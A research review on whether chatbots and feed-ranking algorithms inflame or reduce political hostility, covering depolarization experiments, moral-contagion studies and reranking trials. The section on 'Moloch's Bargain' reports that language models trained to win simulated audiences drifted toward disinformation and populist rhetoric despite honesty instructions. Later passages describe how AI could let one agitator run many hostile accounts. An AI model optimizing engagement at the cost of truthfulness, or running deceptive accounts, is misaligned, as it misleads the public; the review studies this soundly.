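The chatbot's style may explain some of the remaining effect. In the last two studies, it was instructed to be warm and self-deprecating, to acknowledge what was reasonable in the other side's views, and to admit where its own side was wrong. Few real partisans argue like that. But this style can't be essential, because the experiment with Space Invaders used a plainer instruction and found at least as large an effect.

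More surprisingly, political conversations with an AI made people warmer toward their political opponents, whereas animosity did not fall when Santoro and Broockman had human opponents discuss their disagreements. The researchers suggest that people can listen to an AI's arguments more openly because nobody is there to judge them. This is plausible, but no experiment has directly compared human and AI opponents on this point.

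### An opponent who agrees with you

Kim and colleagues separated the effects of party and opinion, which are hard to tell apart in ordinary political conversation because a person's party usually indicates their position. Each of the 1,983 participants chose an issue and wrote down a position on it. A chatbot then presented itself as a member of their own party or the other one, and either agreed or disagreed with them. Participants whose chatbot shared both their party and their opinion were the comparison group for the other three groups.

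A chatbot opponent that agreed with participants lowered affective polarization by 5.3 points, mostly because participants felt 4.3 points warmer toward the other party. A chatbot ally that disagreed lowered it by 3.1 points, but mostly because participants felt colder toward their own party, not because they liked their opponents much better. A chatbot opponent that disagreed also seemed to lower it, by 3.0 points, but this effect disappeared when the researchers counted only participants who had correctly understood the chatbot's position.

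Kim and colleagues conclude that conversations reduce polarization when they break the expected link between party and opinion. That fits the results on synthetic contact, since a Republican who cares about the environment also breaks that link. But the 5.3-point effect is measured against conversations with a chatbot ally who agrees with everything, which might themselves make people more polarized. If so, part of the difference would come from increased polarization in the comparison group.

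The method can also be dishonest. On an issue such as abortion, a chatbot that introduces itself as an opponent and then agrees with the user gives a misleading impression of what opponents think, even if some of them do hold that view. Participants noticed this and rated these chatbots as less representative of their parties. People trying to reduce conflict can mislead by presenting only agreeable opponents, much as conspiracy promoters can by selecting facts that suit them.

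People were most satisfied with the ally who agreed. After talking to the agreeing opponent, they were less willing to have another such conversation, by 0.63 points on a five-point scale. This matters because most of the effects fade, so people would have to keep having these conversations to sustain them.

### Arguing for the other side

Teachers sometimes ask students to argue for a position they reject, hoping to make them more open-minded. In *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) tested whether this works with an AI. They had 469 Americans argue with a chatbot about issues such as voting by mail. Some defended their own opinion and others defended the opposite one, and the chatbot always argued against them. Another 58 people wrote essays alone.

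The gap between how participants rated people who agreed with them and people who didn't shrank more when participants defended their own view than when they played devil's advocate (a difference of *d* = 0.21). The researchers had expected the opposite. A likely reason for the result is that participants defending their own view read good arguments against it, while devil's advocates read a fluent AI's case for what they already believed.

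*The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity* found nearly the opposite with human debaters, who were still less hostile weeks after arguing for the other side. Those participants had 25 minutes to prepare, and peers later judged whether they sounded sincere, so they had to work harder at thinking like an opponent. A human student is also less likely to overwhelm participants with arguments for their real opinion than GPT-5.1, the model Zhu and colleagues used.

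Overall, the AI conversations lowered polarization no more than writing an essay did. Among people who defended their own side, the conversations seemed to lower it more (*d* = 0.33), but there were so few essay writers that the difference fell just short of statistical significance. The gain did not appear in a second session two weeks later, but that session covered a different issue, so the gain may have lasted only toward opponents on the first issue.

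The conversations may also have weakened support for democratic norms. That support fell among people who defended their own view against the AI, compared with essay writers (*d* = 0.35). This could be partly an artifact, because many participants had already given the most democratic answers possible, which made a fall easier to detect than a rise. Still, the result resembles the megastudy's finding that a treatment can improve feelings toward opponents while making democratic attitudes worse.

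### Moderate views, unchanged feelings

AI can also be used to bring people's positions closer together, in the hope that they will then feel better about each other. In *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, Walter (2025) had GPT-4o try to move Americans toward the middle of a seven-point scale on aid to Ukraine. All 811 participants started on one side of the midpoint or the other.

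The persuading chatbot moved people 0.39 points closer to the middle than a control chatbot did. Walter still found an effect a month later, in a follow-up disguised as an unrelated survey. People reported better understanding those who held very different opinions, but they felt no warmer toward them and were no more likely to think that such people shared their moral values.

This result is more informative because Walter had instructed the control chatbot to validate people's opinions and leave them more confident, which should have made the persuading chatbot look better by comparison, including on feelings. The control chatbot also provides some evidence about whether AI can inflame conflict, because the gap between liberals and conservatives did not widen among people who talked to it.

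A second experiment compared AI directly with a fixed text. People received arguments for moderation on immigration from a chatbot, from a human who would earn a dollar for changing their mind, or as a plain list. The chatbot and the human could use exactly the arguments in the list. The list moved people furthest toward the middle, but Walter found no significant difference between the three.

The chatbot may have improved feelings slightly more. People enjoyed it most, and only that group came to see opponents as more morally similar to themselves, by 2.9 points out of 100. But when Walter gave participants a dollar to divide with an opponent, all three groups gave away about the same amount, 20 to 25 cents.

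Argyle and colleagues compared generic, tailored and interactive messages, and similarly found that messages could moderate people's positions without making them more tolerant of opponents. The messages generally moved positions on immigration and on politics in schools by 2.5 to 4 percentage points, but only interactive conversations about schools made people more likely to see opponents on the issue as reasonable and worthy of respect. In many of those conversations, tolerance of different views was one of the AI's arguments, so that argument, rather than the change in positions, may have made people more tolerant.

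When an AI suggested better ways to phrase messages to an opponent in the earlier experiment, respect increased but positions stayed the same. Together, the two results suggest that an AI can change people's respect for opponents without changing their positions, and vice versa. People who want to reduce hostility should therefore target it directly, since compromise on policy may do little to reduce it.

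### When the chatbot is a bad listener

These chatbots were all meant to calm people, or at least to argue politely. Hruschka and Appel came closest to testing the opposite in *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence*, which reports two experiments with 1,035 Americans. A chatbot argued against each participant's most extreme political opinion, on gun regulation, for example. One version acknowledged the person's views and asked questions about them, while an "unreceptive" version avoided any phrase that might signal openness. A control group chatted with an AI about firefighters.

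Both political chatbots made people's opinions less extreme by about the same amount, but they had very different effects on how people felt about those who disagreed with them on the issue. On a feeling thermometer, people who had talked to the good listener were warmer toward these opponents than the control group (*d* = 0.23) and warmer than people who had talked to the unreceptive chatbot (*d* = 0.55). The difference between these two effects implies that the unreceptive chatbot left people about 0.32 standard deviations colder toward their opponents than the control group, which had chatted about firefighters.

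The first experiment also included a chatbot that was polite but asked no questions. People who talked to it were no warmer than the control group, but much warmer than those who talked to the unreceptive chatbot. This suggests that rudeness does harm, and that making people warmer takes more than ordinary politeness.

That is only weak evidence that inflaming is easier than calming, because a second measure doesn't show the same harm. People who talked to the good listener rated opponents more favorably on traits such as selfishness and intelligence than people who talked to the unreceptive chatbot did, and the difference from the control group was the same size (*d* = 0.31). This implies that the unreceptive chatbot had no effect on these ratings. A hostile manner doesn't always backfire either. Zhu and colleagues tested a chatbot that argued to win and could open with "No offense, but...".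 Among people defending their own view, it reduced polarization about as much as a collaborative one did.

More importantly, Hruschka and Appel's unreceptive chatbot argued about policy in an unpleasant way, but they did not tell it to make anyone dislike their opponents. An AI trying to inflame people would presumably talk about the opponents themselves and what they had done, and it could do so while being charming to the user.

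### The missing head-to-head test

To settle premise 1 for hostility, researchers would randomly assign people to an AI instructed to make them dislike their political opponents, the same AI instructed to make them like their opponents, or an unrelated chat. We found no published experiment of this kind, nor one that tested only the instruction to increase dislike.

The available substitutes do not test whether conversations with AI make people more hostile to political opponents. PsyPost's *Just a few chats with a biased AI can alter your political opinions* describes an experiment in which 299 partisans talked with language models, some of which had hidden instructions to answer with a liberal or conservative slant. The experiment examined opinions and decisions, not hostility. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* describes an attempt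 to raise or lower hostility by changing the order of posts in a feed, but there the AI sorted what other people had written.

The dialogues in which AI promoted or debunked conspiracy theories can partly substitute for the missing experiment. They show that a language model can argue persuasively for either side of a question, and that a model allowed to lie is not noticeably more persuasive when it argues for the truth. There is no obvious reason why an AI would lose this ability when the subject is political opponents.

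The conspiracy experiments are a poor guide to how much people's feelings would change. Walter found that an AI could change beliefs about policy while leaving feelings mostly unchanged, as did Argyle and colleagues. So even if an AI can shift beliefs equally in both directions, it may not shift hostility equally. An AI meant to inflame conflict could also play a political opponent and portray him as a brute, which has no counterpart in those experiments.

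The conspiracy experiments also selected people near the middle of the scale, who could move equally far either way, whereas most partisans do not start there. The Democrats in the longest-running synthetic contact experiment initially rated Republicans at about 20 out of 100, and many gave ratings close to zero. An AI could raise a rating of 20 by 80 points but lower it by only 20, so a feeling thermometer would tend to make the calming effect look stronger than it is. A fair test would need measures with more room at the hostile end, such as how much money people would give up to make an opponent lose some.

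It would also need to be large. Let $A$ be average warmth after the calming conversation, $B$ after the inflaming one and $C$ after the unrelated chat. The difference in strength between calming and inflaming is

$$(A - C) - (C - B) = A + B - 2C$$

The comparison uses the control group's average twice, so random error in that average affects the result more than it would in an ordinary comparison. If the three groups are of equal size, each needs nearly 1,200 people for an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations.

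Hruschka and Appel had roughly 300 participants per group. The unreceptive chatbot's effect on thermometer ratings was larger than the receptive chatbot's by about 0.09 standard deviations, with a margin of error of about 0.28 either way, so the data are compatible with a clear advantage for either one. The missing experiment could use most of their design, but researchers would have to add an instruction to inflame conflict, recruit about four times as many people, and persuade an ethics board that they could undo the damage before participants left.

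## Whether hostile content spreads further

In the experiments described so far, researchers gave every participant the message. Outside an experiment, a post reaches new people only if someone shares it or a platform shows it to them. Premise 3 is that inflaming messages are shared or shown more often than calming ones. Researchers have collected millions of posts that bear on this, but most of the data are about sharing, which is only loosely related to how many people read a post or how it affects them.

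### How outrage could pay

*The MAD Model of Moral Contagion* (Brady, Crockett and Van Bavel, 2020) explains the spread of moralized posts by motivation, attention and platform design. An accusation against the other party catches people's attention, and passing it on shows their friends which side they are on. Platforms then amplify it, because their ranking software predicts which posts a user will react to and puts those near the top. According to *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023), Twitter's software in April 2023 predicted ten kinds of reaction, including retweeting, replying, and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes. A reply counts even if the user wrote it because the post was infuriating.

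People also learn from the reactions to their posts. *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues, 2021) studied 7,331 Twitter users and 12.7 million tweets, and found that users whose outrage earned likes and retweets became more likely to express it again.

This loop can spread hostile posts even if nobody in it wants conflict. It would spread calming posts just as much if people reacted to them as readily, so premise 3 depends on whether people react more readily to hostile ones.

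### Four studies of what people share

Brady, Wills and colleagues (2017) began the modern debate with *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*. They collected 563,312 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change, and counted "moral-emotional" words, such as "hate", which appear in both a dictionary of moral words and a dictionary of emotional words. Each additional moral-emotional word was associated with about 20 percent more retweets, a pattern the researchers called *moral contagion*.

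This result is weaker evidence that hostility spreads than people often assume, because moral emotions include admiration and compassion. In the tweets about same-sex marriage, each positive moral-emotional word was associated with 92 percent more retweets and each negative one with 13 percent fewer. Many people were celebrating at the time, with the hashtag #lovewins. In the tweets about climate change, each negative word was associated with 31 percent more retweets, while positive words had no detectable association. The prevailing mood on a topic therefore seems to matter a great deal, and a peacemaker's messages may spread widely when the mood favors them.

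A year later, in *The spread of true and false news online*, Vosoughi, Roy and Aral examined about 126,000 retweet chains of fact-checked stories from 2006 to 2017. People were 70 percent more likely to retweet false stories than true ones, and true stories took about six times as long to reach 1,500 people. False political news spread furthest. The false stories were more novel, and replies to them expressed more surprise and disgust.

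A modest difference in how likely people are to retweet a story can make a large difference to its reach, because each retweet can lead to others. If each post in a chain leads to $r$ further retweets on average, and $r$ is below 1, the expected length of the chain is

$$1 + r + r^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-r}$$

With $r = 0.5$, the chain has two posts on average. Raising $r$ by 70 percent to 0.85 gives 6.7 posts, more than three times as many. This fits Juul and Ugander's finding, quoted in *A Re-Conceptualization of Online Misinformation Diffusion* (2022), that true and false news spread by similar mechanisms and differed mainly in how infectious they were.

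But false news isn't the same as hostile news. Fact-checkers also choose which stories to investigate, so the data leave out the many true stories that nobody doubted.

*Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden, 2021) came closer to measuring hostility. It analyzed 2,730,215 Facebook posts and tweets by American news organizations and members of Congress, and counted words that referred to each political side, such as "leftist" or the name of a Republican senator.

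| Each additional word of this kind | Change in shares and retweets |
|---|---|
| About the other side | +67% |
| Negative emotion | +14% |
| Moral-emotional | +10% |
| About the author's own side | +5% (not statistically significant) |
| Positive emotion | −5% |

Words about the other side had a larger effect in posts by members of Congress (99 percent) than in posts by news organizations (41 percent). These words also predicted "angry" reactions on Facebook, so many of the posts were probably hostile. But the method counts any mention of opponents, hostile or not. One of the most popular liberal posts simply announced that the House had impeached President Trump. A Democrat's post praising a Republican for working with Democrats would also have counted.

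These three studies are correlational, so they can't rule out that authors write about their opponents when something important has happened, and that people share the posts because of the event. *Misinformation exploits outrage to spread online* (McLoughlin, Brady and colleagues, 2024) adds an experiment. The researchers showed 730 Americans headlines that fact-checkers had rated true or false, half of them chosen to provoke outrage. Participants said they were more likely to share the outrageous headlines, whether true or false. This suggests that outrage causes some of the sharing, although the headlines may have differed in other ways and nobody actually shared anything.

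The same paper analyzed over a million links on Facebook and about 44,500 tweets. Unreliable news sources provoked more outrage than reliable ones, and content from both was shared more when it provoked more outrage. A second experiment, with 745 people, found no significant effect of outrage on how well people could tell true headlines from false ones. So outrage seems to help spread both accurate stories about real wrongdoing and invented ones.

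A 67 percent increase in shares can produce a much smaller increase in readers. Suppose 200,000 people see a senator's post, 180,000 because they follow her and 20,000 because someone shared it. If shares rise by 67 percent and each brings in as many readers as before, the audience grows by about 7 percent, to 213,000. The increase would be much larger for an unknown author whose readers nearly all come through shares, or if the extra shares led the ranking software to show the post to more people.

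None of the four studies compared inflaming posts with posts written to calm people down. Rathje and colleagues came closest. They found that posts mentioning only the other side got 2.3 times as many shares as posts mentioning only the author's own side, but praising one's own party isn't an attempt to calm people down either.

### Does moral contagion replicate?

In *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021) reproduced the 2017 result from the original data. They then applied the same method to six other sets of tweets, on topics including COVID-19, #MeToo and Brexit, and found moral contagion in only two. In the COVID-19 tweets, the effect disappeared once they controlled for the same factors as the original study, such as the number of followers the tweet's author had.

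They also tested a deliberately absurd hypothesis, that tweets spread because they contain the letters X, Y and Z. These letters predicted more retweets in four of the six datasets, and in five they predicted retweets better than moral-emotional words did. One possible reason is that longer tweets contain more of these letters and also more to interest a reader. The letters are not a plausible cause of retweets, so a correlation of this kind is poor evidence that moral-emotional words are a cause.

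In fairness to the original study, one of the six sets contained only tweets with more than 1,000 retweets, so it is hard to learn from that set why some tweets spread and others don't.

The original team replied with more data in *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks* (Brady, Rathje and colleagues, 2025). They ran a preregistered replication on 849,266 messages and found 15 percent more sharing per moral-emotional word. They also combined 27 studies from five laboratories, covering 4.8 million messages, and found an average increase of 12 percent.

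*Revisiting Moral Contagion Theory in Social Media Data* (Cheng, Rice and colleagues, 2025), a work in progress by a third group, reanalyzed nine sets of tweets from both sides of the dispute. It used a language model, GPT-4.1-nano, to detect moral content instead of counting words from a dictionary. Moral content predicted more retweets in seven of the nine sets, and the effects were often far larger than with a dictionary. For gun control, the dictionary method found no effect, while the language model's labels implied 3.7 times as many retweets.

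I would not put much weight on the larger numbers. When Cheng and colleagues compared each method with human judgments, the language model was right about 72 percent of the time and the dictionaries 68 to 70 percent. Such a small gain in accuracy seems unlikely to explain why one method finds no effect and the other finds a near-quadrupling. The model may also be detecting something else that makes tweets popular, such as having a clear point. Part of the difference could come from the units, since a dictionary counts words and a language model can judge a whole post.

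The new data resolve one of the two objections by showing that moral-emotional posts do get shared somewhat more across many topics, though not all. But more tweets can't show that the words cause the sharing, because the letters X, Y and Z also predicted retweets in new data. The experiment with outrageous headlines is more informative about causation than additional tweets would be.

### What people share, want and believe

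People may share a post they wish they hadn't seen, or one that changes nobody's mind. A platform that ranks posts by reactions can't distinguish between these cases.

Milli and colleagues compared what Twitter showed people with what they said they wanted. In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that recorded the first ten tweets Twitter's software selected for them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, without knowing which list each came from.

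The tweets selected by the software expressed more anger than those in the other list (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility toward the reader's political opponents or own side (by 0.24). Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75 standard deviations. Both lists drew on the same person's account, so this is good evidence that ranking adds hostility beyond what people get from the accounts they choose to follow.

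Users rated the selected tweets slightly more welcome overall than the most recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated the selected political tweets less welcome, by 0.18 standard deviations. People were evidently reacting to political posts they would rather have seen less of.

The researchers built each person a feed of the ten tweets that person said they most wanted to see. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's own selection, but it contained about as much hostility toward the reader's opponents. It mostly removed hostility toward the reader's own side, along with other tweets by opponents, so many people apparently dislike seeing insults only when their own side is the target. The feed's effect on how people felt about the two parties did not differ significantly from that of Twitter's selection.

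A small change to the feed worked better. When several tweets were equally welcome, the researchers chose the less hostile ones instead of choosing at random. This greatly reduced hostility toward opponents without showing people more content from their own side.

The spread of such posts doesn't show that they change anyone's mind. Participants said the tweets Twitter selected made them feel worse about their opponents, by 0.17 standard deviations, but they rated their feelings immediately after each tweet. Milli and colleagues point out that Guess and coauthors changed how Facebook and Instagram ranked posts for up to three months in a 2023 experiment and found no significant effect on affective polarization.

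Widely shared posts may change fewer minds than their reach suggests. Brady and colleagues found in 2017 that moral-emotional words in tweets about gun control and climate change increased retweets more among people who shared the author's ideology than among people who didn't. The extra readers of an attack on Republicans therefore mostly already dislike Republicans. Some people also share links without opening them. McLoughlin and colleagues found that links with more angry reactions had more of these unread shares, but so did links with more of any other emotional reaction, including love.

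Belief can also rise without sharing, as it did when an AI promoted conspiracy theories.

Premise 3 has good support for sharing on Facebook and Twitter in the United States, but weaker support for total effect. The sharing advantage may not be universal, since one field study found that hostile posts drew no more engagement than moderate political ones. If hostile posts reach twice as many people but most of the extra readers are already hostile, the additional reach may add little to animosity, though it could still help someone who wants to mobilize people who are already angry.

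### A loud minority

People tend to overestimate how outraged other Twitter users are, according to research in *Nature Human Behaviour* described in a news report carried by Nordot. One likely reason is that someone who posts twenty times a day counts for twenty times as much in a feed as someone who posts once.

Suppose a town has 1,000 social media users. Thirty of them each write 20 hostile posts a day, and the other 970 each write one friendly post every two days. That makes 600 hostile posts and 485 friendly ones a day, so 3 percent of the users write 55 percent of the posts. If the ranking software gives each hostile post one and a half times as many views as a friendly one, hostile posts account for 65 percent of what people see. Someone who judges the town by its feed could conclude that most residents are hostile.

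These impressions can matter even if no individual post persuades anyone. In the megastudy, correcting exaggerated beliefs about opponents reduced support for violence, so a feed that exaggerates opponents' hostility might increase that support. It is more doubtful that such a feed would increase animosity, because Dias and colleagues found no consistent effect on animosity when they changed these beliefs.

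AI could therefore help an agitator most by letting one person run all thirty hostile accounts, and the posts don't have to be especially good. Peacemakers could run thirty friendly accounts, but they would have to deceive people about how friendly the town is, and they have more to lose than the agitator if someone finds out.

Automation alone does not necessarily favor inflaming conflict or reducing it. Vosoughi and colleagues found that automated accounts sped up the spread of true and false news equally, so false news spread further because of human choices. But their data end in 2017, when bots mostly repeated what people had written.

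### Training a model to win an audience

An AI can also learn which posts get a response, as human authors do, but with far more practice. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied how this kind of learning affects a model's honesty.

The researchers used two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to advertise products, campaign for political candidates and post about news stories. For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote two messages. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, simulated an audience of 20 people with different personalities, who commented on the messages and chose between them. The researchers then trained the writing model on the message that most of the audience preferred. In a second version of the training, the writing model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

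The trained models became somewhat more popular. With the second method, Qwen's social media posts beat those of its untrained version 57.5 percent of the time, and Llama's did 52.4 percent of the time. The researchers had GPT-4o flag messages with various problems to see what else had changed.

| Percentage of messages flagged | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
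| Campaigning: populist rhetoric | 26.7 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| Campaigning: disinformation | 5.7 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.7 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 5.5 |
| Social media: encouraging unsafe behavior | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Advertising: misrepresentation | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 |

Results worsened in nine of the ten comparisons in the table, although the researchers had told the models to stay truthful. The paper's best-known figure, a 188.6 percent increase in disinformation on social media, comes from Qwen, whose rate rose from 1.7 to 4.8 percent, while disinformation in Llama's posts fell by 29 percent. The abstract also pairs a 4.9 percent gain in votes with a 22.3 percent increase in disinformation, but the first figure comes from Llama and the second from Qwen.

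Populist rhetoric is the measure most relevant to conflict. Before training, one candidate's message described him as a defender of the Constitution, and after training it said he opposed "the radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution". But such rhetoric became only 2 to 3 percentage points more common, and the study did not measure whether it made readers dislike anyone. El and Zou tested only Llama's advertisements on real people, who preferred the trained model's version 56 percent of the time. The experiment therefore shows what models learn to write for a simulated audience, but it does not show how far their posts would spread on a real platform.

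A model trained on real reactions might become more hostile than these did. The simulated audience read both messages, thought about them and chose one, which is closer to asking people what they want than to counting their angry replies. Twitter's software selected political tweets for the reactions they were likely to get, but Milli and colleagues found that users wanted those tweets less than the most recent ones.

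No one told the models to attack anyone, but they drifted toward it because attacks won votes. A campaign meant to calm people could drift the same way if it has an AI optimize its posts for engagement, and the campaigners might see the higher engagement as success.

### When attention is scarce

The obvious objection is that writing was never the bottleneck. Readers' time is limited, so another million posts will mostly go unread.

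The costs support this objection. Suppose a person charges \$20 to write a post, and 10,000 views cost \$100. An AI that writes the post for a few cents lowers the total cost by about a sixth for both peacemakers and agitators. If both sides produce ten times as many posts and readers don't read more than before, the share of hostile posts in their feeds need not change.

A campaign can still benefit from writing many drafts at little cost and using only the best one. If the drafts' popularity follows a bell curve and the author can tell which is best, the best of 10 drafts is on average 1.5 standard deviations more popular than a typical one. The best of 100 is 2.5 above, and the best of 1,000 is 3.2 above. Each additional draft adds less, and real authors can only guess which will do best, though a simulated audience like the one in *Moloch's Bargain* might help. Both sides can do this.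 The side whose drafts vary more in popularity would gain more, but none of these studies measured which side that is.

The objection is weakest where few people are competing for attention. In the comments under a local news story, ten hostile replies may be most of what a reader sees. The same is true of rumors in the first hour or two after a shooting, when there may be little else to read about it. In a crowded feed, the balance between inflaming and calming posts depends more on how the platform ranks them than on how easily either side can write them.

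## Raising and lowering hostile posts in social media feeds

Social media companies rarely let outsiders change how they rank posts, so for years most experiments on ranking needed a company's approval. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) avoided needing approval by using a browser extension that rearranged people's feeds on X, formerly Twitter, before the posts appeared on screen. *Science* published the final version in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.

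In this study, the same AI ranked feeds so that some people saw more hostile posts and others saw fewer, which allows the two effects to be compared. No study has yet made that comparison for conversations with AI.

### One week on X

The extension worked in four steps.

1. When someone opened the "For You" feed, which X's software selects, the extension intercepted each batch of about 35 posts.
2. A small language model picked out the political ones.
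3. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a larger model from OpenAI, checked each political post for eight attitudes that the depolarization megastudy had measured, including partisan animosity, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. A post that expressed at least four of them counted as hostile.
4. For one group, the extension pushed all hostile posts far down the feed. For another, it inserted an extra hostile post at a random position in each batch. Each group had its own control group, whose feeds stayed as they were.

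The 1,256 people who finished the study were Democrats and Republicans who joined in July and August 2024, during the presidential campaign. Politics had to make up at least 5 percent of their feeds. The extension changed nothing for the first three days, then reranked the feeds for a week. It also placed short surveys between the posts, and participants answered a longer survey the day after the experiment ended.

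| Compared with the control group | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people, including controls | 727 | 529 |
| Hostile posts seen | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth toward the other party, rated in the feed (0–100) | +3.24 | −2.56 |
| Warmth toward the other party, rated the day after (0–100) | +2.11 | −2.48 |
| Anger, rated in the feed (0–100) | −5.05 | +5.13 |
| Sadness, rated in the feed (0–100) | −3.68 | +4.38 |

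A week of reranking moved feelings about opponents by 2 or 3 points in either direction. The confidence intervals are wide. For ratings on the day after, they run from 0.15 to 4.06 points of warming and from 0.17 to 4.79 points of cooling, so both only just exclude zero. The effects did not differ detectably between Democrats and Republicans.

These effects are smaller than those of most depolarization treatments, but people in the megastudy had just watched a video or read a text that was obviously about political hostility. In the reranking experiment, 74 percent said the extension had not affected their experience of X, and the rest mostly mentioned things unrelated to the reranking, so they were less likely to have changed their answers to please the researchers.

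The changes in anger and sadness did not appear in a survey the day after, which asked people how often they had felt each emotion on social media during the past week. Piccardi and colleagues also found no significant effects on the other seven attitudes, including support for violence, after correcting for the number of attitudes tested. Similarly, treatments in the megastudy that reduced dislike of opponents often did not reduce support for violence.

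### How much each hostile post matters

The two effects are about the same size, but one group's exposure to hostile posts changed much more than the other's. Dividing each effect on the day after by the change in exposure gives

$$\frac{2.48 / 23.1}{2.11 / 91.2} \approx 4.6$$

Per percentage point of exposure, adding hostile posts changed feelings roughly 4.6 times as much as removing them. This ratio combines figures from separate experiments by Piccardi and colleagues, who did not calculate it themselves. If the ratio were reliable, it would be the strongest evidence so far that ranking favors conflict.

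The ratio between the effects of adding and removing hostile posts isn't very reliable. If adding them had the same size of effect per percentage point as removing them, a 23 percent increase would cool people's feelings by about 0.5 points, which is within the margin of error for the actual result. The difference between the two rates is only about 1.6 times its standard error, and researchers usually want about 2 before they believe a difference is real. The ratings people gave in the feed yield a lower ratio, 3.1, with similar uncertainty.

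Comparing the effects per post instead of by percentages exaggerates the difference, because people would never have scrolled far enough to see most of the posts that the extension pushed down. The extension pushed down 85 posts per person on an average day and added 11, which makes the effect per post about nine times as large for added posts. But before the reranking began, people saw an average of 158 posts a day, of which about 17 were hostile. People therefore saw roughly 15 fewer hostile posts a day when the extension pushed them down, and 4 more when it added them.

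The added posts were also unusually hostile, because the extension drew them from the 100 most hostile posts that X had recommended in the past day to other participants on the same political side. They were probably harsher than most of the posts the other group lost, and probably attacked the other party more consistently. An ordinary feed also contains attacks on the reader's own side, as Milli and colleagues found on Twitter, and losing those may affect warmth toward opponents differently. Some of the 4.6 could therefore come from the choice of posts.

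The calculation also assumes that each hostile post has the same effect, however many others a person sees. If each further post in a day matters less than the one before, then adding four posts to 17 should have had less effect per post than removing 15, and the ratio understates how much easier it is to inflame people than to calm them. But removing the first few hostile posts might instead produce most of the warming, with little added by removing the rest. In that case, removing four posts might warm people as much as adding four cools them, and the ratio would come from comparing a large reduction with a small increase. An experiment that removed only 23 percent of hostile posts would help show which is true.

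Offense-dominance compares the two sides at equal effort. For someone who controls the ranking, effort depends little on how many posts are moved, because the AI has to process every political post whether it raises or lowers the hostile ones. Running the extension for a week took about the same effort in both directions and produced shifts of 2.5 and 2.1 points, which is a tie. The effect per post matters more to an agitator who doesn't control the ranking and can only try to get one more hostile post in front of people.

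An agitator does have more room to go beyond the changes tested. The 91 percent cut already removed nearly all hostile posts, while the increase only raised them from about 11 percent of the feed to about 13. Nobody knows what would happen at 40 percent, and an experiment to find out would be hard to justify.

### Do people respond more to hostile posts?

Rathje and colleagues found that posts by politicians and news organizations got far more shares when they mentioned the other side. But in the feeds that Piccardi and colleagues recorded, people reposted hostile political posts about as often as other political posts (0.66 percent versus 0.67 percent of those they saw) and liked them less often (4.6 percent versus 5.2 percent). Both kinds of political posts got more reactions than posts about other subjects.

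Both findings can be right. Rathje and colleagues counted a post's total shares, which depend partly on how many people the software shows it to, while the figures from X are rates per post seen. X had also already selected posts it predicted each person would react to. Dull, moderate posts would seldom have appeared in the feed, so the moderate posts that did may have been unusually appealing.

In an eight-week experiment on Bluesky, a social network similar to X, only 13.6 percent of participants ever engaged with toxic content, and the most active 5 percent accounted for three-quarters of that engagement (*Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, 2026). An average rate can therefore be a poor measure of engagement among the people who do most to spread hostile posts.

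In the first version of their paper, Piccardi and colleagues report no detectable change in visits, time spent, likes or reposts when they raised or lowered the number of hostile posts. But The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* reports that people with fewer hostile posts in their feeds spent slightly less time on the platform. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) hid toxic posts on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks, and people also spent less time there and saw fewer ads. Hostile posts may hold people's attention without earning more likes, which gives platforms a commercial reason to keep them.

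### Six months on three platforms

Besides demoting hostile posts, another way to make a feed less hostile is to show people more posts that bring the two sides together. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested this on Facebook, Reddit and X at once. They chose three ranking algorithms through a competition among researchers and added two of their own.

Participants installed a browser extension, which randomly assigned them to one of the algorithms or to a control group. The analysis covers the 9,386 people who kept the extension for at least a week. The study ran from September 2024 to February 2025, with surveys when people joined, just before the presidential election, and just before the inauguration in January.

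| Algorithm | What it did | Change in polarization (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity or reasoning | −0.015 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, threats and moral outrage | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defied political stereotypes, such as a prominent conservative supporting a Democrat | −0.020 |
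| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value | −0.011 |
| Add News | Added posts from 95 reliable news outlets with varied political leanings | −0.044 |

Only the second and last results are statistically significant. The difference between the first two rows is well within the margin of error, so it is not good evidence that demoting hostile posts has a larger effect than promoting friendly ones.

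Across all five algorithms, polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations on a measure that combines feeling thermometers with questions about how comfortable people are having friends from each party. On the thermometers alone, the gap between people's ratings of the two parties shrank by 1.5 points, from a typical gap of about 40. That change narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance.

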